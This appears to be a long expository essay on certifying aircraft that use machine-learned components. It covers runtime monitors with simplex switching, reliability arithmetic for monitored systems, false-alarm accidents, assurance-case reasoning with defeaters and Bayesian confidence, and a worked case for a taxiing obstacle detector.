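The rule can be short because it allows a wide range of behaviour. A flight that retracts its gear at 200 feet satisfies it, and so does one that waits until 4,000. Whoever writes the rule can set the limit anywhere between what good flights do and what is dangerous, and for landing gear that gap is wide enough that a round number will work. The gap is much narrower for a car passing a pedestrian at the kerb, because someone waiting and someone about to step out may look the same until the last second.

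All but an acceptably small number of good flights must satisfy a safe-flight model, and every unsafe flight must violate it somewhere. The gear rule alone would miss many unsafe flights, including an aircraft about to land on its belly. The landing-gear horn, a small monitor of this kind, detects that case. But its first version sounded on every take-off, so good flights violated its rule.

A usable model of safe flight needs many rules. Alves and colleagues would divide the model into parts that run side by side and share a few variables, such as the phase of flight and any non-standard procedure in force. One part would apply to all aircraft, and international bodies or safety authorities could maintain and certify it. Another would hold the figures for each aircraft type. Rushby suggests that the industry write the rules together, starting from the FAA's handbooks, and update them after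 every incident. Pilots could override an alarm and record that they disagreed with it, which would help identify rules that may be wrong.

It is much easier to test whether good flights satisfy the model than whether unsafe flights violate it. If engineers run the model's rules on recordings of 3,000 good flights and get no alarm, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one good flight in 1,000 would set one off. There is no comparable collection of unsafe flights, and the worst kinds may never have happened, so engineers have to rely on accident reports and on safety analysts thinking of what could go wrong.

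Conventional monitors check one function, such as fuel management, against properties taken from its requirements. Alves and colleagues want to monitor the whole aircraft and its surroundings instead, partly because a learned function may have no such requirements and partly because human pilots also make mistakes. They report that poor monitoring and a failure to challenge the other pilot contribute to most accidents attributed to crew error.

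### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm helps only if something safe happens next. In the *simplex architecture*, which control engineers proposed in the 1990s, the response is automatic:

1. A capable *primary* controller flies the aircraft. It may be a neural network, and nobody can assure it to the required level.
2. Many times a second, a *monitor* checks whether the aircraft is still well inside the region from which a backup could keep it safe.
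3. If the aircraft comes close to the edge of that region, a *switch* disconnects the primary and connects the backup.
4. The *backup* is a cruder controller that engineers can verify. It keeps the aircraft safe, though perhaps slowly or uncomfortably.
5. When the aircraft is well inside the region again, the switch may reconnect the primary. The condition for returning should be stricter than the one for leaving, or control may flip back and forth.

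The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, and hardly at all on the primary.

The switching condition has to be stricter than the safety property it protects. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 25 km/h, or about 7 metres per second, and the backup simply brakes at one metre per second squared. If the monitor and the brakes need half a second to react, the aircraft travels

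7 × 0.5 + 7²/2 = 28 metres

before it stops. The switch must therefore act when an obstacle is still 28 metres away. A monitor that waited until the aircraft was about to hit something would be correct and useless. If the obstacle sensor has a range of only 20 metres, no switching condition works at this speed, and the aircraft has to taxi at about 21 km/h or less.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* how the standards body ASTM has generalised this reasoning. For every condition in which designers want the primary to operate, they need a monitor that would detect misbehaviour and a backup that would keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid the primary to operate in that condition, as with taxiing faster than 21 km/h. The monitor, switch and backup also need the assurance level that the primary's job calls for, so a level A job requires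 a level A monitor.

### When two probabilities can be multiplied

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of code and had a target of no more than one failure in every 1,000 times it has to act. The other is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, started from this case and worked out how to combine a claim about failure rate with a claim about having no design faults. They then extended the result to a primary system and its monitor.

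Let *p*_A be the probability that the primary fails dangerously on a given occasion. Let *p*_B be the probability that the monitor is faulty, meaning that there is at least one dangerous failure it would miss. Then

P(undetected failure) = P(primary fails *and* monitor misses it)
≤ P(primary fails *and* monitor is faulty)
= *p*_A × *p*_B

The inequality holds because only a faulty monitor can miss a failure. The bound is cautious because it treats a faulty monitor as missing every failure. The last step holds because whether the monitor contains a fault is fixed by its design, so a failure of the primary does not make such a fault more or less likely. If *p*_A and *p*_B are each 1 in 1,000, the chance of an undetected failure is at most 1 in a million.

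The same multiplication is wrong for two channels that each merely fail once in 1,000 demands. Some demands are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for both channels. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, each channel fails on a tenth of those, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but both fail together on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

demands, a hundred times more often than the product suggests. Experiments with programs that separate teams wrote for the same task have confirmed that such programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. The product is valid for a monitor only because *p*_B is not a failure rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, restate this condition: one channel must be simple enough that it could be perfect.

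The one-in-a-million figure is an average over two possibilities, and assessors do not know which one an airline will get when it buys the aircraft. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is fault-free and will never miss a dangerous failure on any aircraft. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a fault, in which case every aircraft of the type has the same fault and undetected failures could be as frequent as failures of the primary.

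Assessors' doubts about the two channels may also be linked. If the primary fails in testing because its developers misunderstood what safety required, the monitor's developers may have misunderstood it too. For systems like Sizewell B, Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a separate term, *C*, for causes common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*. With 1 in 1,000 for each channel, the total is 11 in a million, of which 10 come from the common causes, so improving either channel would barely change the total. For a monitored aircraft function, they think *C* can be smaller because it only has to cover shared equipment such as sensors.

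#### What a monitor could do for a learned component

The draft standard for learned components in aircraft goes no higher than level C, but a monitor can raise the level of the whole system. Littlewood and Rushby report that aircraft guidelines, as they stood in 2012, suggested that a level C operating channel with a level A monitor could serve as a level A system. A calculation can support this. Airlines can accumulate enough experience to show that a component fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. If the probability that its monitor is faulty is 1 in 10,000, multiplying the two gives at most one failure in a billion hours.

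Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software, and the example uses the most favourable value in that range. It also requires that shared sensors cause danger much less than once in a billion hours, and that there is always a safe backup.

Alves and colleagues set a much lower requirement for a monitor of the whole aircraft. They suggest, "plucking a number from the air", that 90 per cent confidence in its perfection would be enough. They call this feasible, but it reduces the risk only tenfold. For there to be only one undetected catastrophe in a billion hours, the rest of the aircraft, including the learned system and the remaining pilot, could get into such danger only once in 100 million hours, which no test programme can show. Their figure makes sense if the new aircraft is already nearly as safe as today's and the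 monitor makes up the difference.

### False alarms

Adding a monitor introduces a kind of failure that did not exist before. Alves and colleagues put both kinds into one bound:

risk per hour ≤ *c*₁ × *F* × *p*_B + *c*₂ × *f*

Here *F* is the rate at which the aircraft gets into danger, *f* is the rate of false alarms, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the losses from a missed danger and a false alarm. Engineers can reduce *p*_B by making the monitor more cautious, but this usually increases *f*.

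Alves and colleagues would allow one false alarm per aircraft per year, or roughly one in 10,000 hours. They call the combination of 90 per cent confidence and so few false alarms demanding, but most alarms would still be false. If an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and gets into real danger once in 100,000 hours, a real alarm comes about every 33 years, so only one alarm in 34 would be real. Pilots might well learn to ignore them, which is why Alves and colleagues would not treat a false alarm as harmless even if the pilot can override it.

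In 1997, an alarm of this kind endangered American Airlines flight 903. A monitor on the Airbus A300 checked one of the aircraft's data networks for faults. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign of bad data from the network. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset the network, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified. High confidence that it was fault-free would not have helped, because a high roll rate was a poor indicator of a network fault.

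Measures to prevent false alarms can also suppress real ones. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was issuing the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They themselves would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

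Both accidents support deriving monitored properties from the aircraft's safety argument instead of from component requirements. They also show that even a one-line property can be wrong.

### Monitoring what a camera reports

A monitor that relies on a camera network to find obstacles will miss every obstacle the network misses, as with the taxiing rule discussed earlier. Alves and colleagues accept that nobody has an independent way to monitor whether a vision system has interpreted a scene correctly.

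They offer a partial check. If a car's position and a good map imply a petrol station on the left and a mailbox on the right, the monitor can check that the vision system reports them. A system that fails this check is plainly not working, but passing shows that it is at least "awake", in their word. Maps contain only fixed objects, however, and a network that recognises petrol stations very well can still be poor at recognising people pushing bicycles at night.

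A map can be used to test the camera, but it can also help a monitor check clearance from fixed obstacles without one. If an accurate map shows obstacles such as the lighting towers that an Antonov An-124 hit in 2010, the monitor can use the aircraft's position and wingspan to calculate its clearance. The map would not show a truck parked beside the taxiway.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) consider comparing several sensors with one another and with a continuously updated model of the surroundings, in a set of argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl. If five sensors are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right 99.1 per cent of the time. However, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the sensors may all miss an object that was absent from the training data, so developers would need evidence that the errors are independent.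 They also discuss checks for unfamiliar inputs and unstable outputs. Neither check is enough, because a familiar input can produce a wrong output that is stable and within every limit the monitor applies.

Their design keeps machine learning out of the monitor, even though it could improve detection, because a learned monitor might be as hard to verify as the component it checks. Rushby similarly suggests that a monitor could use the same sensors as the primary but interpret their data more simply. To keep a car in its lane, for example, the primary has to find the lane, while the monitor only has to check that nothing is in front of the car or coming towards it.

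Rushby thinks such monitors would surely have prevented two fatal Tesla crashes and the death of the woman whom Uber's test car hit in Tempe. The Tempe case partly supports him, because the car had detected her several seconds before the impact. At 45 miles per hour, a car that brakes hard needs about 30 metres to stop. A rule to brake for anything solid in the lane within that distance would not have required classifying her. But it would have triggered braking only once she was in the lane, and braking earlier would have required predicting her path, which the software got wrong. The rule might also make a car brake hard for a drifting plastic bag when a lorry is close behind the car. Rushby's "surely" is too strong, though the monitor's task would have been much easier than that of the system it checked.

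### Flying on without an assured backup

An aircraft in the air needs a backup that can keep flying, and sometimes no verified one exists.

When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, the automation detected the problem but had no safe response. At cruising altitude, the speed at which the wings stall is only slightly below the speed at which the airflow over them breaks down, so without airspeed data nobody can be sure of staying between the two. Pilots are taught to respond by holding the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust constant, which is difficult in cloud and turbulence. The automatic throttle locked the thrust, but the pilot flying disabled it, misread the situation and put the aircraft into a stall that lasted until it hit the ocean.

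Following their principle of never giving up, Alves and colleagues think an increasingly autonomous system could do somewhat better than disconnect. It could estimate the airspeed from satellite positioning and the last good readings, and fall back on fixed pitch and thrust if it could no longer make an estimate. The pilot could then look for the fault. None of this would be assured in the usual sense. Alves and colleagues would accept weaker evidence for the procedure but still insist on a thorough search for everything that could go wrong.

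United flight 232 was an even harder case. In 1989 it lost all its hydraulics, and with them its normal flight controls, so the pilots steered by giving the engines different amounts of thrust. An adaptive controller might be able to do the same, although nobody could certify it as safe. The simplex architecture would then have to work in reverse, switching from the verified controller, which no longer works, to one that nobody can verify. The ASTM approach would forbid operation in conditions with no assured backup, but that doesn't help an aircraft already in the air.

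A monitor is still useful here for preventing the system from entering such a mode unnecessarily. Alves and colleagues think the safe-flight model could provide that assurance. It would have to distinguish a real loss of airspeed data from a brief disagreement between sensors, and flight 903 shows how easily designers can get such a distinction wrong.

Handing control to the pilot is not a dependable alternative. The more of the pilot's thinking the automation has taken over, the less the pilot may know about the situation at handover. The single pilot may also be busy fighting a fire.

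### How large the monitor becomes

Even the gear rule still needs a definition of "emergency" and an exception for an aircraft flying to a repair base with its gear locked down. The monitor also has to establish the facts its rules depend on. Rushby cites Emirates flight 521, which crashed in 2016 during an aborted landing. Alves and colleagues mention speculation that the landing-gear system treated the aircraft as airborne and allowed the wheels to retract, while the system that provides go-around thrust treated it as on the ground. A monitor with a similar inconsistency could apply the wrong rules.

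Fisher, Collins and colleagues make a similar point about a parallel proposal in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*. They would extract a safety model from a system's certification documents and have the system check, in operation, whether it is still within its certified limits. They acknowledge that this takes considerable awareness of the surroundings and of how the system's actions affect them. It is easy to detect that a sensor which should report 20 times a second has dropped to 10, but detecting incorrect readings that arrive on time is often harder.

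The number of rules matters because the reliability result depends on confidence that the monitor is fault-free. Suppose each rule has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. A monitor with 100 rules then has about a 90 per cent chance of being entirely right, which just meets the target that Alves and colleagues set. With 1,000 rules, the chance is 37 per cent. Dividing the model into separate parts makes it easier to review but does not change this calculation.

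Alves and colleagues call it "a daunting challenge" to design a monitor that can handle all critical situations and is still simple enough to verify. They recommend starting with a small set of rules, perhaps from the rules of the air or a vehicle code. Rushby warns that many expert systems, an earlier attempt to capture specialists' knowledge as rules, became hard to maintain as the rules multiplied.

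### Solved, reduced or moved?

For hazards such as excessive speed, low fuel or landing gear in the wrong position, monitoring greatly reduces the specification problem. The limits refer to quantities that instruments measure, there is usually a margin between good and dangerous behaviour, and the same rules can apply to every aircraft of a type, whatever software flies it. Many more people will check a shared public rule than the requirements for one company's component.

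For hazards that a camera has to recognise, most of the problem becomes ensuring that the monitor has accurate information about its surroundings. A perception contract can specify how large the errors in that information may be, but it gives the monitor no way to detect them. Using a monitor is still worthwhile if a simpler sensor can make a narrower check, such as whether there is anything solid ahead. If that check requires another learned component, the original problem largely remains.

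Monitoring also cannot reveal hazards missing from the model, so the people who write the model have to identify them, as they do for conventional requirements. Their list of hazards can be much shorter than a full account of good piloting, but for any hazard they omit, the aircraft depends on the learned system as much as it would without a monitor.

### Standards and flight experience

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is a published standard for this approach, which it calls *run-time assurance* and presents as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. It was written for uncrewed aircraft, but may also apply to parts of crewed ones. One commercial attraction is that a manufacturer could use components from the car industry without the development records normally required in aviation, and could update the complex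 function after certification with less new approval work. The worked examples include an autopilot based on machine learning and a system that takes over when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground.

The standard also allows a human to act as the backup. This may suit a drone with an attentive operator on the ground, but for an airliner with one pilot it brings back the handover that Alves and colleagues want to avoid.

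The work that Nagarajan and colleagues review contains only early flight evidence. A 2016 study of autopilots for small aeroplanes reported preliminary results from crewed and uncrewed aircraft. NASA's Traveler project developed an architecture in which several monitors protect an uncrewed aircraft at once. Several monitors can conflict, however, as when the terrain monitor commands a climb that the airspace monitor prohibits. Follow-up work in 2020 proposed choosing between them according to risk. These projects tested whether the architecture can work, and none of them could have accumulated the flight hours needed to show an airliner's level of safety.

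US authorities are still working out what to require. Brat and Pai have written preliminary recommendations on runtime assurance for NASA, intended to help the FAA and industry develop regulations and guidance. The research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* also assesses runtime assurance, among other strategies. The ASTM standard currently gives an applicant an architecture and a method for finding the safe boundaries, but the applicant still has to work out those boundaries for the particular aircraft and write them into its specification as requirements.

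## Building an assurance argument when the requirements are incomplete

An applicant who has worked out the safe boundaries for a monitor must still persuade a regulator that the monitor, the test results and the limits on use together make the aircraft safe. For conventional software, it is enough for the developer to meet the objectives of DO-178C. Learned components have no finished list of objectives, so Alves and colleagues recommend an explicit assurance case instead.

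### Why write the argument down?

A fixed list of objectives becomes a problem when one of them no longer fits. Suppose the developer of a taxiing system points out that code coverage is almost useless for its neural network. A regulator working from the list can waive the objective or insist on it, but cannot tell how either choice would affect safety. In an explicit assurance case, coverage is evidence for the claim that the tests exercised the software thoroughly, and reviewers can ask what else would support that claim. Alves and colleagues add that any credible method has to connect evidence to safety by some argument, so the only new step is writing that argument down. They would like future versions of DO-178C and ARP4754 to be templates for assurance cases, which would keep existing practice for the conventional parts of an aircraft.

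One advantage of a fixed list is that the applicant did not write it. Applicants who write their own argument also choose the claims and the evidence, and people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) identifies this tendency, confirmation bias, as the main objection to assurance cases. It has caused serious harm. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

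Rushby's remedy is to have several reviewers with different points of view look for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a step in the argument might fail. One defeater for a proof is that the tool that checked it may contain an error, and a second check with an independent tool can defeat this in turn. The written case should keep both the defeater and the reply, so that later reviewers can judge them. The remedy is sensible, but it depends on reviewers who have the time and independence to find fault.

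### Weighing evidence and checking reasoning

Alves and colleagues divide an argument into two kinds of step. An *evidential step* goes from evidence to a claim, for example from test results to "the detector rarely misses a vehicle". A *reasoning step* goes from smaller claims to a larger one. Evidence is never conclusive, so reviewers weigh it and accept the claim if the weight passes a threshold. Reasoning steps must meet the stricter standard of *deductive validity*, which means that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true.

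One way to weigh evidence is to ask how much better it fits the claim than the opposite. For evidence *E* and claim *C*, one measure that Rushby discusses is

(P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not *C*)) / (P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | not *C*))

which is 1 for decisive evidence and 0 for worthless evidence. Suppose a detector passes 300 tests without a miss, and the claim is that it misses one obstacle in 10,000. Such a detector would pass all 300 tests 97 per cent of the time. A detector that misses one in 100 would do so only 5 per cent of the time, so as evidence against that possibility the result scores 0.90. But a detector that misses one in 1,000 would pass 74 per cent of the time, and against that possibility the same result scores only 0.13. Rushby recommends such calculations for training reviewers' judgement and for setting standards, not for routine use in every case.

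Requiring each reasoning step to be deductively valid exposes gaps in the argument. If an aircraft avoids vehicles, people and lighting towers, it does not follow that it avoids everything it must not hit. The step becomes valid if the developers add the claim that these are the only things it must not hit. Rushby insists that this is a legitimate move. The added claim is exactly as doubtful as the gap it fills, but it is now explicit and needs evidence, and a reviewer who thinks of a dog on the taxiway can see that it is false.

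Many writers on assurance accept weaker steps, in which the smaller claims strongly suggest the larger one but do not prove it. Rushby objects that anyone who accepts such a step admits that something is missing without knowing what it is or how much it matters.

#### Adding up the doubt

Doubt can accumulate even in a valid argument. If a case rests on 50 independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 8 per cent. To be 90 per cent confident in the whole case, reviewers would need about 99.8 per cent confidence in each claim. Rushby considers multiplying the probabilities or judging the whole case by its weakest claim. He thinks the simplest option is to accept the top claim once every piece of evidence has passed its threshold. This avoids false precision but requires very high thresholds, which he does not specify.

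In the NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined published methods for calculating confidence in an argument. They found that proponents usually supported a method with one example in which it gave a plausible answer, and they constructed other examples in which the methods gave implausible ones. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Multiplying the confidence levels of individual claims can also give implausible answers. If the developers merge the 50 claims into 25 broader ones, and reviewers again give each 95 per cent, the result rises from 8 to 28 per cent although nothing about the aircraft has changed.

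Another method counts defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score written as 8|10, meaning that the developers have resolved eight of the ten defeaters they identified. The score does not measure how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A team could raise it to 98|100 by listing and resolving 90 trivial defeaters.

### Indefeasibility and unknown dangers

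Strong evidence and valid steps are not enough if the developers have overlooked something. Rushby illustrates this with an example from Bertrand Russell. A woman sees a clock showing two o'clock and believes that is the time. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has a reason for her belief, but it is true only by luck, and she never considered that the clock might have stopped.

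An argument is *indefeasible* if its authors and reviewers have searched so thoroughly that they expect no new information to overturn it. Alves and colleagues use this as their test of completeness, with the search covering both hazards to the aircraft and defeaters of the argument. They think applicants and certifiers have failed in their duty if they have not made a comprehensive attempt at this search.

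The test is demanding for any system, and nobody can honestly claim to pass it in unpredictable surroundings. In that case, Alves and colleagues would accept a catch-all subclaim that there are no dangers beyond the ones listed. Nobody can offer evidence for it, since having evidence about a danger would mean knowing of it. They admit that this "fakes" indefeasibility and leaves an ugly gap in the case, but they would rather the gap be visible than hidden. They think it is better still to change the system or the argument until no unknowns remain.

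The catch-all makes the argument more honest but doesn't make the aircraft safer. A regulator still has to decide whether to approve the system, and the theory gives no rule for doing so. It would help to require developers to report how they searched for dangers, for how long, and what the last few reviewers found. If the tenth reviewer was still finding serious ones, there are probably more.

### Prior confidence and failure-free flights

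A good assurance case makes later experience much more informative. Let *p* again be the probability that the software is fault-free, and *q* the chance of a failure on each flight if it is not. After *r* flights without a failure, the probability of reaching *n* flights without one is

(*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ʳ)

Nobody knows *q*, so *conservative Bayesian inference* uses the value that gives the most pessimistic answer. Rushby explains that the statisticians Strigini and Povyakalo proved that such a worst case exists.

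Suppose an assurance case justifies *p* = 0.9, and the aircraft completes 1,000 test flights without a failure. What is the chance that the next 10,000 flights also go well? The worst value of *q* is about 1 in 4,000. A much larger value would probably have caused a failure in the tests, and a much smaller one would do little harm in 10,000 flights. With this value,

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.064) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.779) ≈ 0.93

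so the chance is at least 93 per cent. Without any assurance case, and treating all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, it would be about 9 per cent. On his page at SRI, Rushby summarises the result as a tenfold multiplier: *m* failure-free flights justify reasonable confidence in another 10*m* if assurance has already provided 90 per cent confidence, but barely in another *m* if it has not.

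The same calculation can start again from 11,000 flights, then from 121,000. After five rounds the fleet has completed 161 million flights, which is roughly how many an aircraft type makes in its working life. Rushby thinks this is the best explanation of why aircraft certification works. The authorities approve a small fleet for a short period, and its operating experience justifies approving a larger fleet.

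However, 90 of the 93 percentage points come from *p*. If the assurance case justified only 50 per cent confidence, the result would be about 60 per cent. The result depends mainly on *p*, a judgement that no accepted method can check. The early passengers are also helping to collect the evidence.

#### What changes for a learned component

Rushby counts a system as faulty if its requirements do not capture what people want, even if the software meets them. When requirements are incomplete, "fault-free" therefore has a clear meaning only for the stated safety properties. Learned components also make mistakes routinely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts that nobody can expect driving software built on machine learning to be fault-free.

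Assessors can start from a weaker belief about the failure rate instead. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from beliefs such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, then finds the most pessimistic assumptions that fit them. For example, suppose assessors are 80 per cent confident before testing that a detector misses at most one obstacle in 10,000. They then need about 1,730 encounters without a miss to become 95 per cent confident that it misses at most one in 1,000. The 3/*n* rule, which uses no prior belief, requires about 3,000.

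This is a useful saving, but somebody has to justify the 80 per cent. Rushby complains that developers of self-driving cars mostly collect miles without any such prior confidence. Driving is also a slow way to encounter rare situations. He had heard of a collection of scenarios in which 26 accounted for half of the accidents involving pedestrians and another 5,287 accounted for the rest.

The records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish one kind of error from another. A log might show four errors in 50,000 decisions about whether to brake, without showing whether they were needless stops or missed obstacles. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that even attempts to use such a log cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also point out that when a monitor brakes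 and nothing bad happens, the braking may not have been necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and they may get it wrong.

### Approaches to learned components

#### AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method developed by researchers at the University of York for building an assurance argument for the learned component itself. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the installation in the vehicle. Each stage produces evidence and provides a ready-made argument pattern for presenting it. Developers often find problems at one stage that require them to return to an earlier one.

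The first two stages are the most relevant to missing requirements, because they start from a hazard and work towards the component. In the York example, a car might fail to stop at a stop sign. The analysts ask how many missed signs would be acceptable, how far away the car must see a sign in order to stop comfortably, and how many camera frames it gets. They arrive at requirements for the detector:

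- detect stop signs correctly in 95 per cent of frames when a sign is within 80 metres;
- report a sign that is not there in less than 1 per cent of frames;
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

This is much better than "find the stop signs", but the first requirement is dangerously ambiguous. A detector that misses one sign in 20 in every frame would pass if the 95 per cent is an average over all frames, but fail if it applies to each sign separately.

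The second stage turns the three requirements into a form that machine-learning engineers can test. In this case, the model must score at least 0.90 on a standard measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. It must reach this minimum across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects hiding it. These levels give 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every combination that can occur. Paterson and colleagues recognise that a model could reach the minimum score and still fail one of the original requirements, so developers have to show that it meets each of them.

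AMLAS treats the training data as an encoding of the specification and asks developers to justify that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. It does not claim to remove the specification problem. It assumes the wider safety process has identified the right system requirements, and it describes the completeness of the operating conditions as a matter for continuing research.

#### Assurance 2.0 and the dependability perspective

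*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) develops the theory of indefeasible arguments into a method. Developers may use only five kinds of building block, and reasoning steps must be deductive unless that is impossible. Developers must also search systematically for defeaters and record their replies. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) explains that similar blocks came from studying real safety cases and help to separate the deductive parts of an argument from the uncertain ones.

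Developers may reclassify a defeater that survives this search as a *residual doubt*, a risk that people must knowingly accept if they want to use the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, points out that the case has failed if nobody can remove or reduce a significant doubt. It also finds that the framework leaves practitioners to set the thresholds. This flexibility is reasonable for a framework used across industries, but it gives a developer under commercial pressure a lot of freedom to set lenient ones.

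In their later work, Bloomfield and Rushby are less hopeful about assuring the learned component directly. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that critical components require a near-complete understanding of their behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust learned parts as little as possible and guard them with simpler systems. Their 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommends concentrating on the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

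The difficulty is again perception. Any vehicle needs a model of its surroundings, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, maintain that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by a learned perception system. They still consider York's method useful as a source of evidence, but they reject a case that depends entirely on that evidence.

#### Burton's assurance uncertainty

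In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), the safety researcher Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd trace uncertainty in the assurance argument to the complexity of the environment, the task and the model. More testing reduces some of this uncertainty, but in Burton's view some of it is irreducible in an open environment. He therefore thinks developers should report this remaining uncertainty in the assurance case and keep revising the argument after the system enters service.

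Burton and the advocates of indefeasibility agree that doubts should be visible, but they differ over what a developer can promise before release. Indefeasibility requires a reasonable expectation that no new information will overturn the argument, whereas Burton expects new information to change it. His position describes learned components more accurately, but it is easier to abuse, because a developer who stopped looking for doubts too early can claim that the remaining uncertainty is irreducible. A regulator could reasonably accept his position for a delivery robot at walking pace and reject it for an airliner in flight.

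### A small case for a taxiing obstacle detector

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. A camera network looks for obstacles while an aircraft taxis at up to 25 km/h, and conventional software brakes if the network reports one in the path. The developers cannot define "obstacle" in pixels, but they can state partial requirements. The detector must:

- report an obstacle in the taxi path by the time it is 40 metres away;
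- place it within one metre of its true position;
- cause no more than one needless stop in 1,000 taxi runs.

The first figure, 40 metres, comes from the hazard, as in AMLAS. Stopping takes 28 metres, and the other 12 allow about 1.7 seconds for several camera frames to give the same result. A separate argument covers needless stops, which can injure people standing in the cabin.

The domain consists of taxiways at three airports, in daylight, without snow or heavy rain. As a monitor, a laser scanner measures the distance to solid objects and triggers the brakes if one more than 30 centimetres high is within stopping distance. Its software is conventional. The case then looks like this:

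- Claim: in these conditions, the aircraft hits an obstacle at most once in 10 million taxi runs.
  - Subclaim: crews use the system only in these conditions. Evidence: position data, weather reports and dispatch rules.
  - Subclaim: an obstacle blocks the path at most once in 100 runs. Evidence: airport records.
  - Subclaim: the detector misses or misplaces at most one obstacle in 1,000. Evidence: 3,000 independent test encounters without such an error.
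  - Subclaim: the scanner stops the aircraft in time whenever the detector fails. Evidence: code reviews, proofs and braking tests, which justify 99 per cent confidence that it has no faults.
  - Subclaim: the 14 kinds of object in the training labels include everything the aircraft must avoid. Evidence: accident reports, and reviews by pilots and ground crews. *(The missing specification shows here.)*
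  - Subclaim: there are no other dangers. Evidence: none.

If all the subclaims hold, the collision rate is at most

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

This treats the statistical bound on the detector as certain, which a careful assessor would not do. Multiplying by 1/100 for the monitor is legitimate because, as Littlewood and Rushby argued, the figure is the probability that the monitor has any fault, not its failure rate.

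The reviewers then look for defeaters.

| Defeater | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft carries a different version of the network from the one tested | version records | defeated |
| Spray blinds the camera and the scanner together | the domain excludes heavy rain | defeated if the weather reports are prompt |
| Many test encounters were nearly identical | count different objects, days and places, not frames | defeated if 3,000 remain |
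| The scanner ignores anything lower than 30 centimetres, such as a tow bar or a person lying down | none | the claim fails |
| The danger is a trench and not an object | closure notices from the airport | residual doubt |

The low objects are worth working through. Suppose they make up one obstacle in 20, and were therefore the obstacle in only 150 of the 3,000 tests. For them the detector has no backup, and 150 tests without a miss show only that it misses at most 2 per cent. The bound on collisions with low objects alone is then

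1/100 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1 in 100,000

which is 100 times worse than the claim. To keep the claim, the developers need a scanner that sees low objects, or more than 15,000 successful tests with them. They could also claim less. The overall test result was correct and looked excellent, and it took a question about the monitor to show that it did not support the argument.

The trench is a different kind of problem because nobody labelled trenches as obstacles and the scanner detects things that stick up, yet every test could pass without revealing either fact. In practice, "obstacle" in the requirements meant the 14 kinds of object that somebody had labelled, although it seemed to cover everything dangerous. Without a complete specification to connect the two meanings, the case relies on reviewers to notice the difference, and the subclaim about labels gives them a specific claim to check. Checking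 the camera's reports against a map, as Alves and colleagues suggest, would not have helped, because the trench is not on the map either.

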